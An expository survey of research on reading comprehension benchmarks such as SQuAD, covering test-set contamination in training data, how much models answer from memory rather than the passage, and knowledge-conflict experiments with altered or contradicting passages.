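Models can answer many questions from facts they saw in training, without being given a passage. In 2020 Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer found that the largest T5 model could answer half of TriviaQA's test questions with no text to consult. But we can't tell from a closed-book score where in the training data the model got its answers.

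The same year, OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for its benchmarks. The team had meant to remove any overlap before training, but a bug left some in place and retraining would have cost too much. They flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. This caught more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP, leaving too few clean items for a useful comparison of scores. The team then inspected overlaps by hand, and in every case they checked, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information and could not have memorized the answer to a specific question. The conclusion about specific questions is reasonable for the overlaps they inspected, but "only background information" is too reassuring because on SQuAD that information includes the answer.

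Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates how much overlap raised the scores of Meta's own models. It reports no gain on SQuAD and virtually none on Natural Questions, where it classifies 52% of the items as contaminated. Meta's researchers suggest that either contamination doesn't help on SQuAD or their method needs to look for longer runs of matching text.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason to distrust such estimates. The researchers pretrained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with and without SQuAD's development set in the training data. F1 was 9.1 without it, 9.8 with the passages added, and 11.5 with the passages, questions and answers added. They then sorted the questions by how much they overlapped with the training data, as model developers do. The model trained on the answers scored 9.9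 on the "clean" questions and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones. From those two scores alone, a developer would conclude that contamination had little effect.

This is a little unfair to the developers' method. The overlap percentages are the same for the models with and without the leak, so the sorting evidently ignored the added copies, and the "clean" questions had leaked too. A developer who searched the whole corpus would have found no clean questions, much as OpenAI did with SQuAD 2.0. Either way, comparing clean questions with leaked ones doesn't work when nearly all of them have leaked. A model with an F1 of about 10 can barely do the task, so the size of its gains won't carry over to better models. Still, leaked questions with answers plausibly help more than leaked passages alone.

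### Looking for SQuAD's answers in the training data

With an open training corpus, researchers can look up the answer to each question. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this for nanochat, a family of small language models pretrained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The version they searched has about 97 million documents. They ran all 10,570 SQuAD development questions through three steps:

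1. A keyword search retrieves the 100 documents that best match the question.
2. A program checks whether any of them contains a reference answer word for word. For 78.9% of the questions, at least one does.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, looks at up to 256 words on either side of the answer and judges whether the text really answers the question. This removes coincidences, such as the word "Paris" in a document about a song.

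After the third step, 70.9% of the questions were left. Gu and colleagues call these "supported", meaning that the fact needed to answer them appeared in the training data, and the rest "unsupported". The label doesn't show whether the SQuAD passage appeared too, although FineWeb-Edu has a lot of Wikipedia text.

Here are the results for one of the best models, with 2.2 billion parameters. The first measure, which the paper calls exact match, counts an answer as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in the output, so it is looser than SQuAD's exact match. For the second measure, another language model judged whether the answer was right.

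| Questions and text supplied | Reference answer in output | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, no text | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Supported, excerpt from the training data | 51.2% | 58.7% |
| Supported, SQuAD passage | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| Unsupported, SQuAD passage | 61.0% | 73.7% |

The first row shows that models often fail to recall facts that were in their training data. The data contained the answer to every supported question, but the model could produce only about one in six without the passage. For the larger models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, recalled almost nothing, but they also got less than 9% right with the SQuAD passage, so they could hardly do the task at all.

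Memory alone can't explain the score with the passage. The 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 72.1% on supported questions with the passage and 16.7% without it, so even if it answered from memory whenever it could, at least 55 points would still depend on the passage. This assumes that a model can answer as many questions from memory when it is given a text as when it isn't, which is only roughly true. When Gu and colleagues gave a 1.9-billion-parameter model an irrelevant 200-word excerpt, its score on supported questions fell from 12.2% to 9.1%.

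The 70.9% figure is probably too low, because the search stops at 100 documents and misses answers that are worded differently. To check the labels, Gu and colleagues gave a 1.9-billion-parameter model the unsupported SQuAD questions without the passage, and it answered 1.5% correctly. The same model answered only 11.4% of the supported questions correctly. If it answers mislabelled questions correctly at the same rate as supported ones, about 13% of the unsupported questions (1.5 / 11.4) did have an answer in the training data. The true share would be smaller if some correct answers were lucky guesses, and larger if the mislabelled questions were about rarer facts, which the model is less likely to reproduce.

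Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, searched the training data of the open model Pythia for answers to TriviaQA questions. They found support for 10,672 of the 11,266 test questions they kept, or 94.7%. That share is higher than the one for SQuAD, but much of the difference could come from the trivia questions, the different corpus, or the method, which added a second search by meaning for questions that the keyword search had failed to support.

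### Does familiarity help a model read?

With the SQuAD passage in the prompt, the model scored 11 points higher on supported questions than on unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that parametric knowledge adds to what the passage provides. If they are right, a SQuAD score partly measures how well the test matches the training data, even when the model uses the passage.

But the two groups of questions may also differ in the form of their answers, which could affect both the label and the score. A question counts as supported only if some document contains the reference answer word for word. A name or a year easily meets this condition, but an answer like "movement of the monsoon trough" may not, even if dozens of pages state the same fact. Long or oddly cut answers are therefore likely to end up in the unsupported group, and a model is also least likely to reproduce them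 exactly.

The judge's results support this explanation. Accepting answers worded differently from the reference raised the score by 5.8 points on supported questions and 12.7 on unsupported ones, which reduced the gap from 11.1 points to 4.2. Across the five larger models, the gap was 10 to 13 points when the output had to contain a reference answer and 4 to 6 points with the judge. Wording therefore seems to account for more than half of the gap.

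The remaining four points could come from familiarity, or the unsupported questions could be harder. People also do worse on some kinds of answer, such as verb phrases, and Gu and colleagues did not match the two groups by length or type of answer. Another useful control would be to give both groups to a model with almost no stored facts, such as BiDAF. If BiDAF also did worse on the unsupported questions, the difference would come from the questions rather than from what nanochat had learned. Pretraining a model on text with the names replaced, as other researchers have done, would test the same thing but takes more compute.

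### Passages that have changed since training

Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting the articles that SQuAD came from, so a current paragraph may differ from the one in a model's training data. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used these edits to test familiarity with the passage rather than with the fact. They took edited versions of the passages in six datasets from Wikipedia's revision history. For SQuAD 1.1, this gave 1,531 edited passages and 3,920 questions. They kept only edits that left a reference answer in the text.

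They tested eight open language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, all with public training data. For each edited passage, they found the Wikipedia text with the same article title in the model's training data. They compared the two texts using an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and used the highest similarity as their measure of how close the passage was to the training data. They then sorted the questions into ten bins by similarity and calculated the model's accuracy in each.

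They also asked every question without the passage and removed those the model got right, because it may not have needed the passage to answer them. For the four OLMo models, this removed 2% to 6% of the questions in SQuAD 1.1 but more than half of those in SQuAD 2.0. The prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable", which is the correct answer to many SQuAD 2.0 questions, so if a model gave this reply whenever it had no passage, the filter would have removed all of those questions.

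Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training version. On SQuAD 2.0, the OLMo models lost an average of about 8 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity. On HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine several facts, they lost only about 2 points. The decline remained when the researchers used other embedding models or told the language models to reason step by step.

People did not show the same decline. Doctoral students answered equal numbers of questions from each bin without knowing the paragraphs had been edited. Their accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, so the questions about less familiar passages were still answerable.

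The most dramatic result comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. OLMo 2 7B got 71.1% right in the most similar bin and 12.5% in one of the least similar. The filter removed every question that the model answered correctly without the passage, so its unaided answers to the remaining questions were all wrong. This probably explains part of the low score, because 12.5% is far worse than guessing. If the model falls back on its unaided answer when a passage is unfamiliar, it will be wrong nearly every time. The low score would then be evidence that the model switched from the passage to memory, rather than evidence of a general loss of reading ability. But the bin may hold very few questions, since 12.5% could be one correct answer out of eight.

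Uneven bins are a problem for the whole study. Most edits to an encyclopedia are small, so the high-similarity bins should hold many passages and the low-similarity bins few, but a straight line fitted to the ten bin averages gives every bin equal weight. The large share of small edits may also explain why the same team's earlier experiment, which averaged over all edited passages, found almost no loss for BERT and similar models on SQuAD 1.1.

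The human results also don't prove that familiarity is the cause. A heavily rewritten paragraph might be harder for small models for some other reason, such as clumsier sentences that people can cope with. A stronger test would give both versions of each paragraph to two models trained on different snapshots of Wikipedia. If each model did better on the version it had trained on, familiarity would be the only good explanation. Wu and colleagues used models with different training data but did not make this comparison.

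In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with physics and mathematics papers. When they blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts published after the models' training data ended. On a second set of papers, the drop was 0.7 to 2.3 points for three other models. On new reasoning questions that a language model wrote from such papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for the later papers. Having seen a text seems to help most when the test reproduces its wording. SQuAD falls in between, because crowdworkers wrote the questions in their own words but the passages are copied directly from Wikipedia.

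### Leaked questions and answers

To measure the effect of leaked test items, researchers can leak some deliberately. Palavalli and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large on items from SQuAD or the Children's Book Test, then trained it normally on a separate part of the same dataset. Some models got the test items themselves, and others got the same number of different items from the dataset. These are the F1 scores:

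| Added to pretraining | SQuAD | Children's Book Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 | 19.8 |
| Other items from the dataset | 64.5 | 45.1 |
| The test items | 65.1 | 53.9 |
| The test items without their passages | 51.9 | 47.4 |

Training on SQuAD's test items raised F1 by more than 9 points, but training on other SQuAD items raised it nearly as much. The half-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On the multiple-choice Children's Book Test, training on the test items raised the score almost 9 points more than training on other items did.

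Leaking SQuAD's questions and answers without the passages lowered the score. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that the format was too different from the test. That can't be the whole explanation, since other SQuAD questions, also without passages, gave a score of 59.0. GPT-2 Large did not retain many answers. Even when the researchers trained it on the test items as its final step, its F1 was only 66.5. Larger models memorize more, so these results can't show that a leak would help a current model so little.

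Some current models have memorized test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four recent open models a few solved examples and a test question, then let the models keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the question, any options or passage, and the answer in full. They then recalculated each score with the leaked items marked wrong.

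SQuAD was not among the 20 benchmarks. The closest to it was DROP, where the four models reproduced 1.9% to 3.3% of the items and lost 1.1 to 1.4 points. On TriviaQA, no model lost more than 0.3 points. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the items, and its score fell from 98.6 to 14.2.

The drop on OpenBookQA overstates how much the leak raised the score, because the model might have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 95.8 without reproducing any of the items. The leak could therefore have added just a few points to the Baidu model's score, or many more if the model is weak at science, and the recalculated score doesn't show which.

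The DROP figures could be too high or too low. DROP has several questions per passage, many of them formulaic, so a model could copy the passage from its prompt and write another test question by chance. All four models had similar rates on DROP, including two that reproduced little on most other tests, which fits that explanation. But the count could also have missed some leaks, because the models could write only 256 tokens, which leaves little room for a whole passage with its question and answer. A model may not need leaked questions to score well on DROP. The one-billion-parameter model in *HRM-Text* (2026) scored 81.1 on 5,904 DROP questions that had no measured overlap with its training data.

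The effect of contamination also depends on how many copies of the test are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added a mathematics test to the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but rose sharply at around 100. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems. A SQuAD answer should take fewer repetitions to memorize, because it is usually only a few words long, whereas these models had to reproduce a whole worked solution.

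Rewording test items doesn't always remove the benefit of a leak. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 100 test items. The model then answered all 100 correctly, along with 98 of 100 rewritten versions. A model can evidently learn an item's content as well as its wording. When that happens, a tester who compares scores on the original and reworded items will find almost no difference and may wrongly conclude that nothing leaked.

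### When passage and memory agree

An unaltered SQuAD passage usually agrees with the other sources a model has trained on, so a model that remembers the fact will answer correctly whether or not it uses the passage. Questions about remembered facts are therefore the least useful for testing whether a model answers from the passage or from memory.

The 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model got 1.5% of the unsupported questions right without the passage and 55.4% with it. A right answer was 37 times as common with the passage, so when the model gets one of these questions right, it almost certainly used the passage. On questions that the model reliably gets right without any text, the passage can't raise its accuracy, so this ratio is at most 1 and a right answer is no evidence that the model read the passage.

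The wording of an answer is sometimes a small clue to whether it came from the passage or from memory. If the passage has an unusual phrase where most sources have a common one, a generative model that returns the unusual phrase has probably taken it from the passage. An answer like "gravity" gives no such clue because the word is common enough to have come from either.

The share of uninformative questions also grows as models improve. The smallest nanochat models got at most 0.5% of the supported SQuAD questions right from memory, and the largest got 16.7%. Current commercial models are far larger and have trained on far more text, so they presumably remember the answers to many more. A SQuAD score of 90 from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it used the passage than the same score was for BERT.

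Testers can remove the questions that a model already answers correctly without the passage, as Wu and colleagues did, but the remaining questions will tend to involve obscure facts and awkward answers. To keep a familiar question, they have to change the passage.

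## When the passage contradicts what the model remembers

Suppose a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, and the question asks whom the country fought in the First World War. A model that answers "Germany" can't have found the answer in that sentence. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) altered existing passages in this way to measure how often models answer from what they learned in training. The paper calls a disagreement between the passage and this learned, or parametric, knowledge a knowledge conflict.

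### Replacing the answer

The method is called entity substitution, and it has five steps:

1. Find questions whose answers are people, places, organizations, dates or numbers. A program that recognizes names does this automatically.
2. Ask the model each question with its original passage, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage. The usual replacement is a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as "Taiwan" for "Germany".
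4. Ask the same question about the altered passage.
5. Sort the replies into the original answer, the substitute, and anything else.

If pₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and pₛ is the share that give the substitute, then

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 30 of 200 questions, the substitute to 120, and something else to 50. Its memorization ratio is 30 / (30 + 120), or 20%. A second model that gives the original answer to 10 of the same questions, the substitute to 40, and something else to 150 also has a ratio of 20%, although it followed the passage on a fifth of the questions, compared with three fifths for the first model. The ratio excludes replies in the "anything else" group, so it is hard to interpret without the size of that group.

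In the original experiments, many replies were neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues trained the generative model T5 on Natural Questions, and on altered passages it rarely gave the substitute more than half of the time. They looked at 40 of the replies that matched neither answer, and in almost half of them the model had made up an answer that wasn't in the passage. One altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". Other replies were reasonable. When a passage said that Abby graduated from "Canberra" and took her master's at Georgia State, the model said she went to college at Georgia State.

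Some of these replies occur even without a conflict. When the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

They also tested a span reader built on RoBERTa. Its memorization ratio was close to zero because it could only select text from the passage, which no longer contained the original answer. But it picked a wrong span for at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and for 27% on NewsQA.

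### What made models rely on memory

Larger models relied on memory more. The ratio rose from below 15% for the 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version, both on the training questions and on development questions whose answers also appeared in the training set.

Much of this memory came from the training questions. For a T5 model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% on development questions whose answers appeared in the training set and 1.5% on the rest. Pretraining had covered facts of both kinds, so the model was evidently repeating answers learned for this task more than facts learned from the web. Part of the difference may be because the questions with new answers were about less familiar things. Pretraining also contributed, since the largest model relied on memory more than smaller ones did when the answers were new.

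Longpre and colleagues also varied the quality of the training passages. A search program supplied one passage for each question, and they made the passages worse by taking lower-ranked results. Models had higher memorization ratios when their training passages contained the answer less often. When a training passage lacks the answer, the model can lower its error only by memorizing the answer, and it learns that the passage is often no help.

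The substitute's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia views, had a smaller effect. The model was more likely to adopt the substitute if it was a famous person, but only on questions close to its training data. Nonsensical substitutes, which a person would also suspect were misprints, made the model rely on memory much more. When a name replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

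The researchers then added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer.

| Questions | Memorization ratio, before and after | Exact match on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Development set, familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Development set, new answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
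| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The last column is more informative than the ratio, because a model can lower its ratio just by learning to copy any name of the right type. The seven-point gain on unaltered passages with new answers suggests that answering from memory had been interfering with the model's use of the passage. The gain could also come from how the added examples were selected. The researchers could only alter passages that contained the answer, so the passage was useful in every added example, and that alone would teach a model to use passages more.

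### Readers trained on better passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with a reader that can take in up to 100 passages at once, and found that it seldom answered from memory. They replaced the answer in all of the passages. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Passages per question in training | Questions with the answer in those passages | Passages in the test | Memorization ratio |
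|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 1 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 100 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1 | 1.5% |

Reliance on memory depended on how often the passages had contained the answer in training. In the last row, the reader trained with 100 passages hardly ever answered from memory, even when it got a single passage in the test, which counts against the explanation that a hundred altered passages are simply more convincing than one. Longpre and colleagues found the same dependence on training when they varied the search results, so the two papers disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Reliance on memory was more common on TriviaQA, where the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

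A low ratio shows that the answers came from the passages, but not that the model understood the passages. Chen and colleagues also edited sentences so that they no longer supported any answer, for example by changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Their models still tended to return the old answer with high confidence. A model that looks for a date near the question's words would pass the substitution test but fail this one.

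### A model that gives both answers

When the passage and a model's memory disagree, the model could give both answers. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained the largest T5 to write two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. Each question could appear in training with its original passage, an altered one, a random one or none. The target for the memory answer was always the original answer. The target for the passage answer was the answer in the passage, or "unanswerable" if the passage was random or missing.

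One altered passage in the test says that the actor Freddie Highmore was the first person to step onto the moon. The model answered "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory. Across all the altered passages, its answer from the passage was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a T5 model trained only on original passages. A model trained on the same data but giving only one answer scored 85.0%, so the improvement did not come from asking for two answers.

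The second answer is a less reliable guide to what the model remembers. It matched the original answer 31.1% of the time with no passage and 44.7% of the time with a passage altered to give a false answer. The rest of the altered passage had presumably helped the model recall or guess the true answer. The second answer was right much less often, 12.7% of the time, when the correct answer had not appeared in the training set. In 18.5% of the altered cases, the two answers were the same. For example, after "Robert Remak" replaced "Sigmund Freud" in a passage on psychoanalysis, the model named Remak as the founder in both answers.

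The model was also more accurate on altered passages than on the original ones (84.9% against 78.1%). The researchers suspect that the altered text was slightly unnatural and that the model could detect this. If so, part of what it learned was to recognize substitutions.

### Are the altered passages too clumsy?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that replacing a word often leaves a passage that makes little sense. In their example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence that still calls the city the capital of the USA and says it has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", perhaps because the rest of the sentence points so strongly to Washington that the model treated "London" as a mistake.

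The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT to write new passages supporting false answers. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website, and mentions a royal palace and several museums. When models got only two such passages, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model gives its remembered answer rather than the false one, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When they got one passage for each answer, the ratios rose to 43% for ChatGPT and above 60% for GPT-4. A model that gives a false answer when every passage supports it may therefore return to its remembered answer when another passage supports that one.

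The objection is a good one, but clumsy wording explains only some of the replies that didn't follow the altered passages, because people could usually read those passages without much trouble. Longpre and colleagues had people check a sample of them. They found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and marked the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91% of the originals.

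The passages that ChatGPT wrote differ from the altered ones in coherence, but also in that they contain arguments for the false answer and often repeat it. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradicting passage several times could make models follow it at least as much as adding an explanation did.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Expanding the statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer. But in Pythia, a family of older models, inserting a paragraph about plant biology between the statement and the question had about the same effect, raising the rate at which a 2.8-billion-parameter model gave the false answer from 29% to 93%. In other families, the unrelated paragraph sometimes made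 the false answer less likely. Some of the apparent effect of a coherent passage may therefore come from the length and layout of the prompt.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that notices a contradiction can also refuse to choose. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty tested this in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory. They wrote one-sentence passages that supported the remembered answer, contradicted it, or concerned something invented, so that the model could know nothing about it. They then rewrote each sentence in negated and hypothetical forms. Here are some of the passages for "What is bigos?" (a Polish stew), with "zorg" in place of "bigos" in the invented case:

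| | Supports memory | Invented | Contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Bigos is a stew | Zorg is a stew | Bigos is a cake |
| Negated | Bigos is not a stew | Zorg is not a stew | Bigos is not a cake |
| Hypothetical | Bigos could have been a stew | Zorg could have been a stew | Bigos could have been a cake |

The prompt told the models to reply "None" if the passage didn't answer the question. That is the correct reply for every passage in the last two rows.

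On plain statements, all the models scored nearly perfectly when the passage supported their memory or was about something invented. When the passage contradicted its memory, GPT-3.5's F1 fell below 70. In 93% of the errors on contradicting statements, the models declined to answer. They gave the remembered answer in only 7%, such as "The Euro" for a passage that said Germany's currency was the Deutsche Mark.

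The memorization ratio leaves out questions the model declines to answer, so it can miss almost all of the interference from memory. If a model gave the substitute answer 68 times, declined 30 times and gave the original answer twice, its ratio would be 3%, although its memory had probably interfered with nearly a third of its responses.

On hypothetical sentences, most models did best when the passage contradicted their memory and worst when it supported it. Grammar can't explain the difference, since "Bigos could have been a cake" is no easier to understand than "Bigos could have been a stew". Basmov and colleagues suggest that a model finds a possible answer in the passage and compares it with what it remembers. If the two agree, the model gives that answer despite the "could have been". If they differ, it tends to decline to answer, which is correct, but it does so because of the mismatch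 rather than the "could have been". Llama 2 was an exception and more often gave the remembered answer.

A model can follow plain false statements by copying the only candidate in the passage, so the hypothetical sentences are a useful further test. GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts), Llama 2 and Mixtral were almost perfect on plain statements that contradicted their stored knowledge, which on its own would suggest that they answer only from the text. But their scores on hypothetical sentences still varied with that knowledge. These models date from 2023, and 50 short sentences are a small test, so the pattern is more informative than the scores.

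### When the passage is false

SQuAD's scoring would give "Taiwan" full marks, but a user who repeated it in a history essay would be wrong. The right reply depends on whether the user wants the passage's answer or the true one, as it did with the sentence that named London as the capital of France.

Repeating "Taiwan" without comment is arguably poor reading, even when the user wants the passage's answer. According to the psychological account of reading described earlier, people combine the text with their background knowledge to build a picture of the situation. Someone who did this would be surprised to read that the United States had declared war on Taiwan. A reply that gives the passage's answer and points out the problem is therefore better evidence of comprehension than "Taiwan" or "Germany" alone, though exact-match scoring would count it as wrong.

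Current models don't often mention that a passage contradicts what they remember. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, a Gemini model and two open models. They took health, psychology and economics questions from an advanced multiple-choice exam and kept those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question. The models usually chose the document's answer, both on these questions and on one of two existing benchmarks. On the other benchmark, which uses more obviously false claims, they mostly kept their own answers. Only about a third of the replies mentioned any conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often.

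A model may detect a conflict without mentioning it in its reply. Gemini and the two open models pointed out the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in their replies to the user. Models that mentioned a conflict in the reply usually kept their own answer, but Gemini and one of the open models sometimes mentioned it and still adopted the passage's false answer. Those cases are poor decisions rather than reading failures, because the model interpreted the document correctly and detected the conflict.

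A model can also keep its remembered answer when that answer is wrong and the passage is right. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 18% when its memory was right and the evidence false, and 51% when its memory was wrong and the evidence true. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their ability. But the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a ratio of 13% in both cases. Part of ChatGPT's gap could also come from scoring. ChatGPT tended to give long answers, and if the scoring marked a correct remembered answer as wrong, repeating that answer would count as keeping a mistake.

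The same problem affects language models that act as judges. Sun and colleagues describe a passage on treating toothache at home that recommends motor oil and sandpaper. A model repeated this advice, and the answer key accepted that toothache could be treated at home. The judge, GPT-4o, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the reply agreed with the key. On 50 replies, agreement between the judge and a person was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

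### The instruction is part of the test

In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, GPT-4's results depended on which of two prompts it was given. The prompts had performed about equally well on 100 questions from SQuAD 2.0. But when plain statements in the passage contradicted what the model remembered, GPT-4's F1 was below 70 with one prompt and nearly perfect with the other.

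Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five more recent models with different instructions about which source to use. He gave them one false sentence, for example about who directed a film, followed by a question. Without any such instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of the 450 questions were about obscure works, so in some cases the models probably had no firm memory for the sentence to contradict. But on the third of the questions with the most popular subjects, four of the five models still followed the sentence at least 94% of the time.

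When the model's own answer came first in the conversation and the false sentence followed as a new source, Claude's rate of following the false sentence fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. In this version, all five models kept their earlier answer more often on popular subjects. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect. The five models then followed the false sentence, which was still in the prompt, in between 6% and 71% of cases, compared with nearly 100% when they were told to use only the document.

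*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to adopt a passage's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that these properties are better predictors than popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he used the number of edits to a fact's database entry to measure change, but his questions were mostly about who wrote or directed existing works, and those facts rarely change.

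Telling a model to answer only from the passage, or only from memory, doesn't fully stop it from using the other. Sun and colleagues gave six models the same contradicting passages with different tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradicting passages than with agreeing ones.

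Contradictions did little harm when the task was to copy out the sentence that answers the question. Mistral 7B's F1 on this task was 76.7 with agreeing passages, 77.3 with plausible contradictions and 85.2 with implausible ones. This task is the closest to SQuAD, so the result is some evidence that memory interferes little with extractive tests. The other tasks showed more interference, but they were multiple choice and listed the remembered answer among the options, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-3.5's trouble with one-sentence passages also shows that asking for a span doesn't always prevent interference.

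Making the instruction more forceful didn't reliably help. Changing "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral 7B's average over four tasks from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

The form of the question can decide whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues followed the same false statement with either an ordinary question about a country's capital or an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". For Qwen3-14B, the rate of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between the two. A percentage for how often a model answers from memory is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt. They also confirmed that larger models generally rely more on memory, but the effect of training after pretraining varied. It raised the rate of remembered answers by 21 points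 in one family's chat models and lowered it by 13 points in another's.

### Looking inside the model

An answer alone often doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory, so some researchers examine the numbers a model computes before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's output into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, the remembered answer and the false answer from the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows roughly where the preference becomes visible, but not what caused it.

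Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. Training it requires examples whose source is already known. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) use a set of prompts built for such work, which contradict what the model has said on its own. Suppose a model normally says that Paris is the capital of France, and the prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy. If the model then answers "Italy", the answer must come from the prompt, and if it answers "France", the answer must come from memory. They label any other answer as undefined.

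*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in this design. Every training example contains a contradiction, so a probe may learn to recognize how the model resolves contradictions rather than where its answer came from. This is a serious limitation for SQuAD, whose passages normally agree with what the model remembers. A probe might label an answer like "gravity" as coming from the passage, but no one could use the answer to check the label, because the model would give the same answer from memory.

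*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a score that doesn't require the passage to contradict the model's memory. The score measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predicted words, and a large change counts as a sign of parametric knowledge. This assumes that these layers mainly supply remembered facts. Researchers had also sorted some attention heads, which move information between words, into "memory heads" and "context heads", but according to Fouilhé and colleagues, later work found that a head can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly.

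## Passages about renamed or invented things

A passage that says the United States declared war on Taiwan contradicts the model's memory. If the passage instead describes a war between two invented countries, the model has no remembered answer, and the passage looks less like a mistake. A correct answer should then have to come from the passage.

### Names replaced with codes

In 2015, researchers at the AI company DeepMind built a fill-in-the-blank test from news stories on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which summarize their stories in bullet points. The researchers removed a name from one bullet point, and the reader had to work out the name from the story. Some blanks are easy to fill without the story. In the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", the missing word is almost certainly "cancer", and a program that knew only which words tend to occur together in the Daily Mail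 would get it right.

The researchers therefore used a program to find the names in each story and replace them with codes such as @entity14. The program was supposed to give every mention of the same person or thing in a story the same code. *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) explains that the researchers also shuffled the codes for each item, so a model couldn't learn that one code always meant the same person. The Who-did-What news test kept people's real names.

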